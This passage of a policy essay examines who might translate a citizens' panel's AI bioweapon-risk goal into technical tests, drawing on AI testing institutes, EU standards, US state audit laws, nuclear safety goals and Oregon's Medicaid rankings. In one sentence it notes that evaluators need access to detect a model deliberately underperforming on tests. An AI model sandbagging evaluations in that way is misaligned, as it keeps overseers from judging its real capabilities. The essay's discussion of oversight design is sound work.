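The survey gives weaker support to lay panels. The stakeholder group in the table consists of invited interest groups, not citizens chosen by lottery. Participants valued input from academics (1.43) and civil society (1.28) more than input from the public (0.66), and some warned that most people lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. The survey also didn't separate choosing a limit from writing the test for it, so participants couldn't indicate that they wanted citizens to choose the limit and specialists to write the test.

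One result concerns translation directly. Participants from outside the private sector mildly supported deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, with an average rating of 0.70, while those from the private sector were neutral, at −0.08. If developers' staff did the translating, they might see less reason than outsiders to tie a capability test to a level of harm.

The sample came from the OECD's network of experts and from AI researchers at leading institutions, so it reflects the views of people already active in the field. The accompanying public consultation was open to anyone, but only 45 people responded, and at least three of them had also taken the survey. Twelve stressed expert assessment and eight stressed public consultation. The group is too small and self-selected to show what the public wants.

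### Government testing bodies

The UK created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the government's technology department, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Both employ people who test whether models can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They can also work with security agencies, which know more than any company about who might try to build a weapon. That knowledge would help a translator decide what "novice" should mean.

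In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. They published comparisons with earlier models but didn't judge whether the new ones were safe to release. By choosing the tasks, the scoring and the reference models, they did much of a translator's work. They didn't set a cut-off, because no government had given them a limit to apply, but a panel's goal could supply that limit.

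Their main weakness as translators is limited access to models. Governments set up both bodies without the power to demand a model, so they relied on voluntary agreements. A developer that objects to a criterion can then offer less testing time, an earlier version of the model or no access. Access matters less for writing a criterion than for applying it, since a translator can choose a baseline without the model. But a government tester that depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to write a criterion the company would strongly oppose.

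They also depend on their governments, whose priorities can change quickly. When the UK renamed its institute, it said the institute would focus on security, not on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, it announced a partnership with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests. The US Commerce Secretary presented the renaming of the American institute as a move away from regulation that held innovators back. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, describes a wider shift in which governments that had concentrated on AI's harms turned to its economic benefits. He notes that the UK government removed the head of its competition agency in January 2025 for not focusing enough on growth. Officials at a testing body could reasonably conclude that they might be removed for the same reason.

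Dependence on government is also a democratic advantage, because voters can remove ministers and legislators can question officials, while nobody outside a company can dismiss its safety team. The arrangement would work better for a panel if the government had to publish any instruction it gave the testers about the panel's goal. Citizens could then see whether a change in the test came from new evidence or a change of minister.

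### What the EU's Code of Practice leaves to developers

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet their extra duties under the EU AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its safety and security chapter as independent experts appointed by the European Commission. Most leading Western developers signed the code, though Meta refused.

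Under the Code, a signatory identifies the large-scale risks its model could pose, which must always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, it describes how harm could come about, tests the model and estimates the risk. It then compares the result with "risk tiers", levels it has defined beforehand, and releases the model only if it judges every risk acceptable. The law firm BCLP notes that signatories must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market.

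The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do. However, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. It argues that the Code still constrains them, because a company that has fixed its tiers in advance can't quietly loosen them as a release approaches. METR's (2025) safety framework template, based mainly on the Code, contains example wording and sections for the developer to complete.

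One signatory could decide that a model becomes unacceptable when it doubles novices' success at a laboratory task, while another sets the limit at a fivefold increase. If each then tests a model that triples novices' success, the first must add safeguards or hold its model back, while the second may release. Both would have defined measurable tiers in advance and published their reasons, but the procedure doesn't require them to choose the same limit.

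The AI Office could object to the second company's tier. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers, evaluate models itself and, as a last resort, make a company restrict or withdraw a model. If its officials told the company that five times was too lenient, they would be doing part of the translation. But they would not be working from a goal set by a citizens' panel, and the public might never learn what they had asked for.

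The Code's drafting also shows how few people currently do this work. Its vice-chairs include Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper by Koessler and colleagues on risk thresholds. Marta Ziosi and Anka Reuel, also vice-chairs, helped to write two papers on measuring AI risk, by Ziosi and colleagues and by Peppin and colleagues. This overlap isn't evidence of bias, since people who know a subject tend to be asked to write about it. But a government looking for translators independent of the current approach may find that most qualified candidates helped to create it.

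### How standards bodies turn the law into tests

The EU relies on technical standards for the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, and the Commission asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Working groups in their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, draft the text, and the national standards bodies of the member countries vote on it. If the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's official journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law it covers. A company may show compliance in another way, but following the standard is usually easier.

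Here the committee does write criteria. For instance, the Act might require a system to be accurate, and a standard explains how to measure accuracy and what to document. According to iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, the committee's remit is to meet European market and societal needs and mainly to support EU legislation.

The committee's membership has attracted criticism. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, looked at 143 members for its report *Bias baked in* (2025). It found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and 9% from civil society.

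The group argues that companies are writing the rules for their own products in private. *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) adds that the EU had previously used such standards for technical matters, such as machine safety or chemicals in toys. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights, transparency and fairness. Fraser and Bello y Villarino raised a similar worry, that standards bodies end up making value judgements, and there is now evidence about who sits on the committee.

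The group also put its complaints to the Commission, noting that the committee publishes neither minutes nor a list of participants and binds members to confidentiality. The reply, *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), points out that transparency is one of the World Trade Organization's principles for standard-setting and part of a code of conduct that all participants have to follow. The committee reminds them of the code at the start of each meeting. This partly answers the worry about how members behave, but the code doesn't change who takes part or let outsiders find out which company proposed a particular clause.

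There are better defences of the system. National bodies cast the formal votes, so a majority of members isn't a majority of votes. Consultants may work for many kinds of client, so the 55% overstates the share of seats that AI developers hold. The Commission can refuse to list a weak standard. Companies know which requirements engineers could carry out. The EU has also tried to widen access. Since June 2023, a European Commission forum has studied who can take part through national standards bodies, in a project led jointly by CEN-CENELEC and a small-business association.

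These points reduce the concern but don't remove it, because the working groups settle most of the wording before anyone votes. An organisation that can pay someone to attend every meeting for two years will influence far more clauses than one that only comments on the final draft. A panel's goal would probably enter the process as one comment among many.

Standards committees are also slow. The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. At that speed, work on a bioweapon criterion would have started with the models of 2023 and finished after several generations of more capable ones had been released. Yoo prefers flexible processes with many participants and different standards for different industries. He also wants acceptable risk measured against what would happen without the AI system rather than against zero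 risk. That is sensible, but somebody still has to decide what would happen without the system, which is the baseline problem again.

### Private verifiers and auditors in the United States

California signed two laws on outside assessors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates "independent verification organisations", auditors that a state agency designates as competent to assess AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they will use, and the law defines these organisations partly by their ability to identify the metrics behind an assessment. They therefore write criteria as well as assess against them.

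The agency has until January 2028 to publish its requirements for applicants. It must consider their expertise, independence and conflicts of interest, and it can suspend or remove an organisation that fails to follow appropriate standards. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It consults consumer, labour and civil society groups, among others, as appropriate. The law reserves no place for citizens, but the agency may consult any other relevant stakeholder, which could include a citizens' panel.

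Developers may pay for their own assessments at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to please a client, but the developer can still choose whom to hire. Suppose three organisations assess uplift, and they fail any model that multiplies novices' success by more than 1.5, 2 and 4 respectively. A developer whose model triples novices' success would fail the first two assessments, but it can hire the third organisation at the normal fee and receive an honest pass.

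Nobody in that example has broken a rule, and the agency might not consider any of the three cut-offs improper. The organisations must summarise their standards and methods in annual reports to the agency and the legislature, so a careful reader could notice the difference. If a panel's goal applied to all three organisations, or the agency set a common cut-off, the developer would gain much less by shopping around.

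The law doesn't oblige any developer to hire a verifier. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it a voluntary, flexible framework. Developers have some reason to use it, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. According to a California Legislature analysis, verifiers under an earlier version would have certified models that met requirements the verifiers had written. The signed law contains no such certificate, so a favourable assessment carries less official weight than it would have under that version.

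The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors rather than their criteria. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises its main provisions. The state has to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not sell the audits the law covers. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor. Auditors may not seek a job with a client while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the final summary mentions no waiting period. Without one, an auditor who hopes to work for a client soon after the audit has a reason to judge it leniently.

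According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on an earlier draft, the California Chamber of Commerce called the register of AI auditors premature because the field lacked objective standards for judging them. A supporter from the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits with the financial audits that businesses rely on. The Chamber had a point about timing, because financial auditors apply accounting rules that somebody else has written, and the register provides no equivalent. But the lack of rules is also a reason to write the criteria soon, and the Chamber's members would have an interest in what they contained.

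Illinois went further on audits, which its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) makes compulsory for large frontier developers from January 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it was the first state to require them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though the developer may make them read on its premises and restrict their notes. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The developer must publish the audit report with appropriate redactions.

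But the law gives auditors a narrow task. The developer defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The law firm Akerman describes this as checking whether developers follow their own stated protocols. If one developer sets its limit at a doubling of novices' success and another at a fivefold increase, both can receive a clean report for following their own limits. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Cooley expects audits to involve complex judgements about model safety. An auditor could also recommend improvements to a developer's compliance, but the Act doesn't let an auditor replace a lax threshold with a stricter one.

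The Illinois legislature itself made two of the translator's choices. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California already used the same figures, and Anthropic proposed them again in its draft federal bill. New York's law uses 100 people. The Illinois law also excludes information available in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. The baseline is therefore a world without such models, so it doesn't rise with each release, and a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot would give the same answer.

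Legislators wrote this without a laboratory or access to private tests, which suggests that a panel could settle some of the choices itself. The Act leaves the harder ones open. For example, it covers "expert-level assistance" with a weapon but doesn't specify how to measure it or how likely the harm must be.

### Experts who answer to the panel

A panel could instead choose and instruct its own translators. German employment law offers a precedent. Works councils, the elected bodies that represent a company's staff, are made up mostly of people with no technical training. When a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law treats hiring an outside expert as necessary, and the employer pays. The council must still agree the details with the employer, so it is not completely independent.

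For an AI panel, the money could come from a levy on developers, paid into a fund that no company controls. Illinois already lets its agency charge large developers similar fees to cover the cost of running its law. The panel would interview candidates, ask about their past employers and research grants, and approve or reject what they wrote.

Aghion and Tirole's model helps explain why the choice of translator matters so much. In the previous section's worked example, the panel did better with a lightly supervised translator who nearly always shared its preferences (0.75) than with a closely supervised one who often didn't (0.61).

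An expert may still not share the panel's view of where the limit should be. A specialist who has long worried about pandemics may want a stricter limit than the panel does, and one who hopes to work for a developer later may want a looser one. Lay members will also find it hard to judge competence. They could ask each candidate to translate the same past case, such as Claude Sonnet 4's result in Anthropic's 2025 trial, and to explain under which reading of the goal that result would pass and under which it would fail. The answers would show how the candidates use their discretion, which their qualifications would not.

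Panels usually disband after a few weekends, which would leave a panel's experts accountable to nobody unless some members stayed on, with pay, to approve changes. The experts would also have no automatic right to see a model or its private results. They could specify the novice, the baseline, the cut-off and the burden of proof without that access, but they would need some of it to learn whether a proposed task was too easy or whether a model was deliberately underperforming.

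It would therefore make sense for one group to write the criteria and another to run the tests. The panel's experts could draft the criteria, and government testers or accredited auditors, who have or could get access, could run the tests and report what went wrong. Developers would comment publicly on whether a draft was workable, and the experts would have to respond. A developer could still show that a test was impossible, as Anthropic's upper cut-off of 2025 may have been, but it would no longer decide what replaced it. This would cost more and take longer than leaving the work to the company, and it would fail if developers refused to let anyone run the tests, so a law would probably have to guarantee access, as the Illinois Act does for its auditors.

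## How nuclear regulators turned a safety goal into numbers

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear power plants, spent much of the 1980s turning a one-sentence goal for acceptable risk into engineering figures, and it documented the work unusually well. Its appointed commissioners set the goal after public workshops and written comments. Because no citizen panel took part, the case can show how officials translated the goal, but not whether citizens would have accepted the result.

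### The goal in words

After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety objectives better. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes what followed. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of experts that advises the NRC, proposed a first set of trial numbers. The committee considered choosing the criteria a mainly social and political task, and estimating the risks a technical one. In 1981 the NRC held two workshops with people from industry, public interest groups and universities. It published a draft in 1982, revised it in 1983, and spent two years comparing the revised version with some of its past decisions. It adopted the final policy in August 1986.

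The policy has two goals. The first is that nuclear plants should leave individuals with "no significant additional risk to life and health". The second is that their risk to society should be no worse than that of other practical ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks. "Significant" is as vague as "meaningful" is in the bioweapon goal.

### Why 0.1%

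The Commission supported the goals with two numerical rules. The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk Americans already face from other accidents. The risk of cancer death from a plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer death risk from all other causes. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026), a survey of national practice, gives the yearly figures that American regulators generally use for these rules. Dividing those figures by 0.1% gives the existing risks on which they are based.

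| | Prompt death | Cancer death |
|---|---|---|
| Existing risk per year | About 5 in 10,000 | About 2 in 1,000 |
| Share allowed to a nuclear plant | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Resulting figure per year | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
| Who it covers | Average resident within 1 mile | Residents within 10 miles |

The Commission chose 0.1% by judgment. It thought the percentage low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, so the rule marks a level that the Commission was confident was insignificant.

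Others chose different numbers. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, also wanted to avoid a significant increase in yearly deaths, but proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000. That is four times the Commission's two figures combined, although the Forum applied it to the most exposed person rather than an average one. South Korea now uses the American figure for prompt death and half the American figure for cancer.

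Part of the second goal compared nuclear power with other ways of generating electricity, but neither of the Commission's numerical rules makes that comparison. The ACRS had proposed a limit based on one in 1980. It cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, and proposed that a nuclear plant should cause fewer than two cancer deaths for the same output. The Commission's rules also leave out contaminated land, which became a major cost of the Chernobyl accident.

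### Whose risk, and how certain

The rule for prompt death applies to the average estimated risk among people living within a mile of the plant's boundary. Suppose 100 people live within a mile. Ten of them, close to the fence, each have a yearly risk of 3 in a million, and the other 90 each have a risk of 1 in 10 million. The average is 3.9 in 10 million, so the plant meets the figure of 5 in 10 million, even though ten residents face six times that figure. The ACRS's trial version was based on the risk to the most exposed individuals instead.

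The 1983 draft averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant. The final policy reduced the radius to 10 miles, because most of the exposure would occur there. A wider circle would have lowered the average by including more people who faced little risk.

Both rules measure the risk to each person, not the number of deaths. Callan, the NRC's top staff official, acknowledged in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective to a Fundamental Commission Safety* (1997) that the second goal concerns society but that the policy had led to calculating risk to an individual in practice. Commissioner Bernthal had raised this concern in 1986. At a risk of 2 in a million a year, a plant with 1,000 people within ten miles would meet the rule while causing an average of one cancer death every 500 years, and a plant with a million people nearby would meet it while causing two every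 year.

To account for uncertainty, the Commission chose mean estimates, which average the possible values of a risk, weighted by how likely each one is. If there is a 10% chance that a plant's risk is 3 in a million and a 90% chance that it is 1 in 10 million, the mean is 3.9 in 10 million, as in the fence example. The plant passes, even though there is a 10% chance that its true risk is six times the goal of 5 in 10 million.

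The 1986 policy called for analysts to estimate how much confidence a result deserved, but Callan reported that the staff had not included numerical statements of confidence when they used the goals. The ACRS's *Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000) recommended stricter engineering limits, set lower when uncertainty was greater, which would have put more of the burden of proof on the plant's operator.

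### The stand-ins that engineers use

Nobody can observe a risk of 5 in 10 million a year, so analysts have to calculate it in three stages. They estimate how often an accident would damage the reactor's core, how often a large amount of radioactive material would then escape, and what harm it would do to people. Because the later stages are more uncertain, regulators use proxies from the first two:

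- **Core damage frequency** should be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. A hundred reactors operating exactly at that figure would have one such accident per century on average.
- **Large early release frequency** should be below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. It counts releases that are large enough, and happen soon enough, that people nearby could die before they are able to evacuate.

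The NRC's staff tied the second figure to the health rule in 1997. Using existing risk assessments, they estimated how rare such releases had to be for plants to meet the prompt-death rule, without making the limit stricter than necessary. Dividing the health figure (5 in 10 million) by the release figure (1 in 100,000) gives 5%. A plant that meets the release figure also meets the health figure if the average person within a mile would have at most a 5% chance of being killed by such a release.

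The same method links core damage to cancer. Dividing 2 in a million by 1 in 10,000 gives 2%, so the core damage figure is strict enough if an average resident within ten miles has no more than a 2% chance of a fatal cancer after such an accident. A plant that only just meets the core damage figure can meet the large early release figure only if its containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material in, prevents such a release in at least nine out of ten core damage accidents.

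An earlier proxy had failed. The 1986 policy suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define the term. In 1990 the Commission accepted that this limit was stricter than the health rules, but thought it was at most ten times stricter. When the staff tried to define a large release, they found that any definition would make the limit at least hundreds of times stricter than the health rules, and the NRC gave up in 1993.

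By then the Commission had told its staff to keep the ACRS's guidelines for proxies in mind. Under these guidelines, a proxy should be consistent with the goal above it, simplify that goal, and make sense to the public, without being so strict that it amounts to a new policy. The guidelines don't require any nuclear knowledge, so a citizen panel could give them to whoever turns its AI risk limits into technical tests.

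### The dispute over core damage

In August 1996 the ACRS recommended promoting the core damage figure from a proxy to a fundamental goal, alongside the health goals. Callan's paper gave arguments for and against the change. The public might understand a core damage goal more easily than a health goal, and estimates of core damage would be less uncertain because they don't depend on what happens after the core melts. But some plants that met the health goals would fail the new one. Without a matching figure for releases, the new goal could also suggest that containment mattered less.

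The table uses two invented plants to show how the figures can conflict. It assumes that a large early release would have a 5% chance of killing the average resident within a mile.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage per year | 2 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| Share of these accidents with a large early release | 1% | 50% |
| Yearly risk of prompt death | 1 in 10 million | 12.5 in 10 million |
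| Core damage figure | Fails | Meets |
| Prompt-death figure | Meets | Fails |

If core damage matters only because it can kill people, Plant A is the better plant, and the proxy should not take precedence over the health rule. But a reactor accident can do harm without killing anyone. In its 1986 policy, the NRC warned that severe core damage could erode public confidence in nuclear power and make the industry unstable. Someone who cares about those harms could reasonably want a separate goal for them. The dispute was therefore partly about what the NRC was trying to prevent, which engineers could not settle by improving their estimates.

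In *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000), the NRC staff proposed a compromise that would make preventing severe core damage a fundamental goal, stated in words, and keep the 1 in 10,000 figure as a proxy. Few people outside the agency wanted a change. At a workshop in November 1999, industry representatives had objected that promoting proxies to fundamental goals would create a much stricter safety goal. A representative of Public Citizen, a consumer group, feared that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its rules.

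The ACRS had also changed its approach. In its April 2000 letter, it saw few problems with the existing goals and asked for a separate policy with limits that each plant would have to meet. It wrote that there was no technical basis for choosing the right balance between preventing accidents and containing them, so the Commission should set it as a matter of policy. Three members disagreed with the request for new limits, partly because people often take such numbers to be more precise than they are.

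In June 2000 the Commission rejected even the version of the goal stated in words. Its instructions, quoted in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), also told the staff to make clear that the safety goals were "goals" and not limits. The Commission had approved adding the core damage and early release figures to the policy as proxies, but it declined to publish the revised text the staff submitted in 2001, and the 1986 statement remains unchanged.

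The commissioners thus kept the final word on the goal, which Aghion and Tirole's model calls formal authority, but the core damage figure had much of the real influence on daily work. Callan had already pointed out that the staff used it to decide which safety improvements to pursue and to review changes at individual plants, so promoting it would have made little practical difference.

Regulators later had to decide who should turn the safety goal into technical measures. The staff wanted a new rule for advanced reactors to make the health figures a licensing requirement. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, reports that the commissioners rejected this. One commissioner voted to let each applicant define its own risk measure, with the health figures as one option. White, whose organisation had proposed a more flexible rule, argues that a fixed requirement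 would have ruled out other sound ways of showing that a reactor is safe.

Under the final rule of 2026, applicants propose both the risk measures and the targets, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*. The NRC still sets some numbers itself, such as a limit of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) for people around the site in the accidents that a reactor's design must withstand, as described in Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). But companies now do some of the work of turning safety goals into numbers, which the regulator did for them forty years earlier.

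### What doesn't carry over to AI

Reactor engineers can connect a broken pump to a death because they know how the parts of a plant interact and have records of how often equipment fails. At the limits above, the risk of prompt death is 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/20, or 5 in 10 million. A similar calculation for the bioweapon goal would need the number of people who want such a weapon, the share who would use the model, their chance of success and the number of people they would kill. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues addresses only the chance of success and was too small to estimate it precisely.

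The Commission also left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its goals, because it had no basis for measuring those risks. The bioweapon goal is entirely about deliberate harm, so the nuclear goals include no number for the risks most similar to it.

The figures for individual risk can't simply be copied either, because a reactor mainly endangers its neighbours, whereas a pandemic could reach everyone. A yearly risk of 2 in a million means an average of two deaths a year among a million neighbours, but about 16,000 among the world's 8 billion people.

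The Commission meant the goals and their figures mainly for judging whether its regulations were strict enough, not as a pass mark for licensing a particular plant. Plants still had to follow the regulations. A panel that wants to stop a dangerous model from being released is asking for a firmer limit.

Some participants at the OECD workshop on AI thresholds replied to such objections that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds. That discussion did start early. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, told Congress that the probability of accidents should be reduced to "an acceptable minimum", without giving a number. By 1973 its staff had suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and the ACRS proposed the same frequency in 1976. But the staff meant an accident that caused radiation doses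 above certain levels, while the ACRS meant one with consequences like those of a mid-sized airliner crash.

American regulators had no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until 1975, and they did not set final numerical goals until 1986. In the meantime, they relied on cautious assumptions about accidents, strong containment and sites away from cities. This history supports stating a goal for AI early and using provisional numbers, as long as other safeguards don't depend on those numbers being right. It gives less reason to expect the numbers to become reliable in time, because a reactor can run for decades after engineers assess it, while the models in the Hong trial were out of date within about a year.

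## What happened when others translated citizens' judgements

The American nuclear commissioners wrote their own safety goal, so the engineers who applied it were not translating citizens' judgements. In Oregon and France, and in three exercises involving AI companies, members of the public said what they wanted, and other people turned their answers into a ranking, a law or instructions for a model. None of these cases produced a limit on bioweapon risk, but the translators faced choices similar to those involved in turning such a limit into technical tests.

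| Case | What the public supplied | Who translated it | Could the public object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon's Medicaid list, from 1990 | Values for health care and ratings of symptoms | A commission appointed by the governor | Yes, at open meetings, though federal disability law proved stronger |
| French climate convention, 2019–2021 | 149 proposals | A legal committee, then ministers and parliament | Members graded the government's response but couldn't amend it |
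| Collective Intelligence Project with OpenAI, 2023 | A ranking of statements about AI safety | The project's staff | Six participants commented on the recommendations |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | Statements and votes on how a model should behave | Staff at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | No formal step |
| OpenAI's model specification, 2025 | Judgements of a model's answers | OpenAI | No formal step |

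### Oregon's first formula

Medicaid is the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. States run it under federal rules and partly with federal money. In 1989 Oregon's legislature set out to cover more people by paying for fewer treatments. It created an 11-member Health Services Commission to rank treatments by importance. Legislators would fund the list from the top until the money ran out, but they couldn't change the order. DiPrete and Coffman, in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, explain that the state wanted to make cuts openly rather than drop people from the programme or underpay their doctors. Both men worked on the plan for the state.

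At Congress's request, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) examined the plan and reported in May 1992. Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, put that report before Oregon's legislators again three decades later. According to the report, volunteers ran 47 community meetings in early 1990, attended by about 1,000 people. These discussions produced a list of 13 values, including prevention, quality of life, the ability to function, cost-effectiveness and personal responsibility.

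The list didn't specify how much each value should count. Participants had also sorted nine kinds of care into "essential", "very important" and "important", which was the closest the meetings came to a ranking, but nobody tabulated the answers. Many participants objected to ranking at all because they thought everyone should have equal access to care, a view that a ranked list couldn't express.

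The commission's first formula divided a treatment's cost by its net benefit and by the number of years the benefit would last. Net benefit was the improvement in a typical patient's quality of life, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). Panels of clinicians estimated how patients would be doing after five years with and without treatment. In a telephone survey, 1,001 residents rated how bad each symptom would be. The table shows the calculation for surgery on chronic middle-ear infections.

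| State after five years | Quality of life | Share without surgery | Share with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | 15% | 1% |
| Trouble thinking clearly, limited recreation | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Perfect health | 1 | 50% | 91% |
| **Average quality of life** | | **0.721** | **0.962** |

The net benefit is the difference between the averages, 0.241. Over 69 years that is about 16.6 extra years of perfect health, so a $1,500 operation costs about $90 per extra year. The result depends heavily on the clinicians' estimates, and it is hard to believe that 15% of patients with an untreated ear infection would die within five years. OTA reviewers checked the net benefit of 35 treatments against published evidence and found 22 of the figures difficult to justify.

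### Why the commission rejected its own results

The commission produced a list with this formula in May 1990 and then abandoned it. According to DiPrete and Coffman, the ranking conflicted with the judgement of every member, doctor or not. Cheap, effective treatments for minor problems, such as teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately expensive treatments for very serious conditions.

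Two invented treatments show how this happens. The first costs $100 and improves quality of life by 0.05 for 10 years, equivalent to half a year of perfect health. The second costs $20,000 and improves it by 0.5 for 20 years, equivalent to ten years of perfect health. The first ranks higher because it costs $200 per year gained and the second costs $2,000, although each patient gains 20 times as much from the second.

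A defender of the formula could answer that it worked as intended, because $20,000 spent on the first treatment would help 200 people and yield 100 years of perfect health, ten times as many as the second. The commissioners objected to letting small benefits for many people outweigh a large benefit for one, and better data would not have removed that objection. The community meetings couldn't settle the matter, because participants had endorsed both cost-effectiveness and services that benefit many people, while some had denied that decisions should rest on cost alone.

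The commission's second method began with 17 broad categories, such as maternity care or acute fatal conditions that patients fully recover from with treatment. Members scored the categories for their value to society, their value to a person who might need the care, and whether they belonged in a basic package. They discussed the scores, revised them and reordered some categories by collective judgement. Within each category they ranked treatments by net benefit. Finally, they went through the list line by line and moved any treatment that seemed to be in the wrong place.

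The commission's staff estimated that this last review moved about a quarter of the 709 items. The OTA found that 53% ended up at least 25 places from where the method had put them, and 24% at least 100 places away. The legislature funded the first 587 items. The review moved 30 items into the funded group and 30 out of it, so the commissioners' own judgement decided whether Medicaid would pay for those 60.

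Net benefit, the only part of the method that used the telephone survey, had surprisingly little effect on the final order. The OTA still credited Oregon with opening coverage decisions to public debate, when other states had largely left them to administrators and legislators. But the formula no longer explained why a particular treatment ranked where it did, so anyone who wanted to know would have had to ask the commissioners.

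### The federal refusal of 1992

Oregon needed federal permission to run the plan, and the Department of Health and Human Services refused it on 3 August 1992. In an analysis that Terdal also reproduced, the department concluded that the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than another person's. That premise conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act.

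The first objection was to the survey, because people without a disability tend to rate life with that disability as worse than disabled people do. The commission had acknowledged this pattern in its own results. Oregon's lawyers argued that the survey had little effect on the ranking. The department replied with Oregon's own analysis, which replaced the survey's values with a constant of 0.5. This would have moved more than 120 services by at least 30 places, and one by 161.

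The second objection went further, because it concerned values that had come from the community meetings. Participants at three-quarters of the meetings had mentioned independence and the ability to perform daily activities. The department held that ranking treatments by whether they restore health and independence favours people without disabilities. The law therefore forbade the resulting ranking, even though the translators had been faithful to what the public said.

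A third objection concerned people with alcoholism. Liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis were at line 690, below the cut-off, and those for other cirrhosis were at line 366, although the success rates were similar. Some participants at the meetings had wanted to give low priority to illnesses related to a person's way of life, and the commissioners may have been following them. But the department treated alcoholism as a disability and found no medical reason for the gap.

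Governor Barbara Roberts revised the plan that November. In a letter quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1992), she wrote that the state still believed its process had been lawful, but that the perception of discrimination could block the plan. The federal government approved the new version in March 1993.

The revision gave the translators more discretion. DiPrete and Coffman recall that the commission had to remove the survey data and could use only two objective factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The refusal letter was less restrictive, since it allowed any neutral factor that took no account of disability. Either way, the commissioners lost most of their measures of health outcomes and relied more on their own collective judgement. Many of the public's values then came back into the list through that judgement, where outsiders couldn't trace them.

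Disabled people had little influence over the survey because it averaged their answers with everyone else's. Their organisations had more success writing to the federal government, which could enforce a legal right even when average opinion was against it. A panel that set an AI limit by majority or average could also give too little weight to a minority who would bear more of the risk, and a translator who followed the panel faithfully would build that mistake into the test.

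### A formula that needed fewer corrections

In 2006 the commission replaced the method again. It sorted treatments into nine categories and gave each a weight, from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for care that makes almost no difference. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) sets out the formula:

score = category weight × sum of impact scores × effectiveness × need for service

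The impact scores cover healthy life, suffering, effects on other people, the vulnerability of those affected and, for some categories, the prevention of complications. For example, treatment for schizophrenia scores 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1 = 3,600, and treatment for a mild sprain scores 5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1 = 2. Net cost is used only to break ties.

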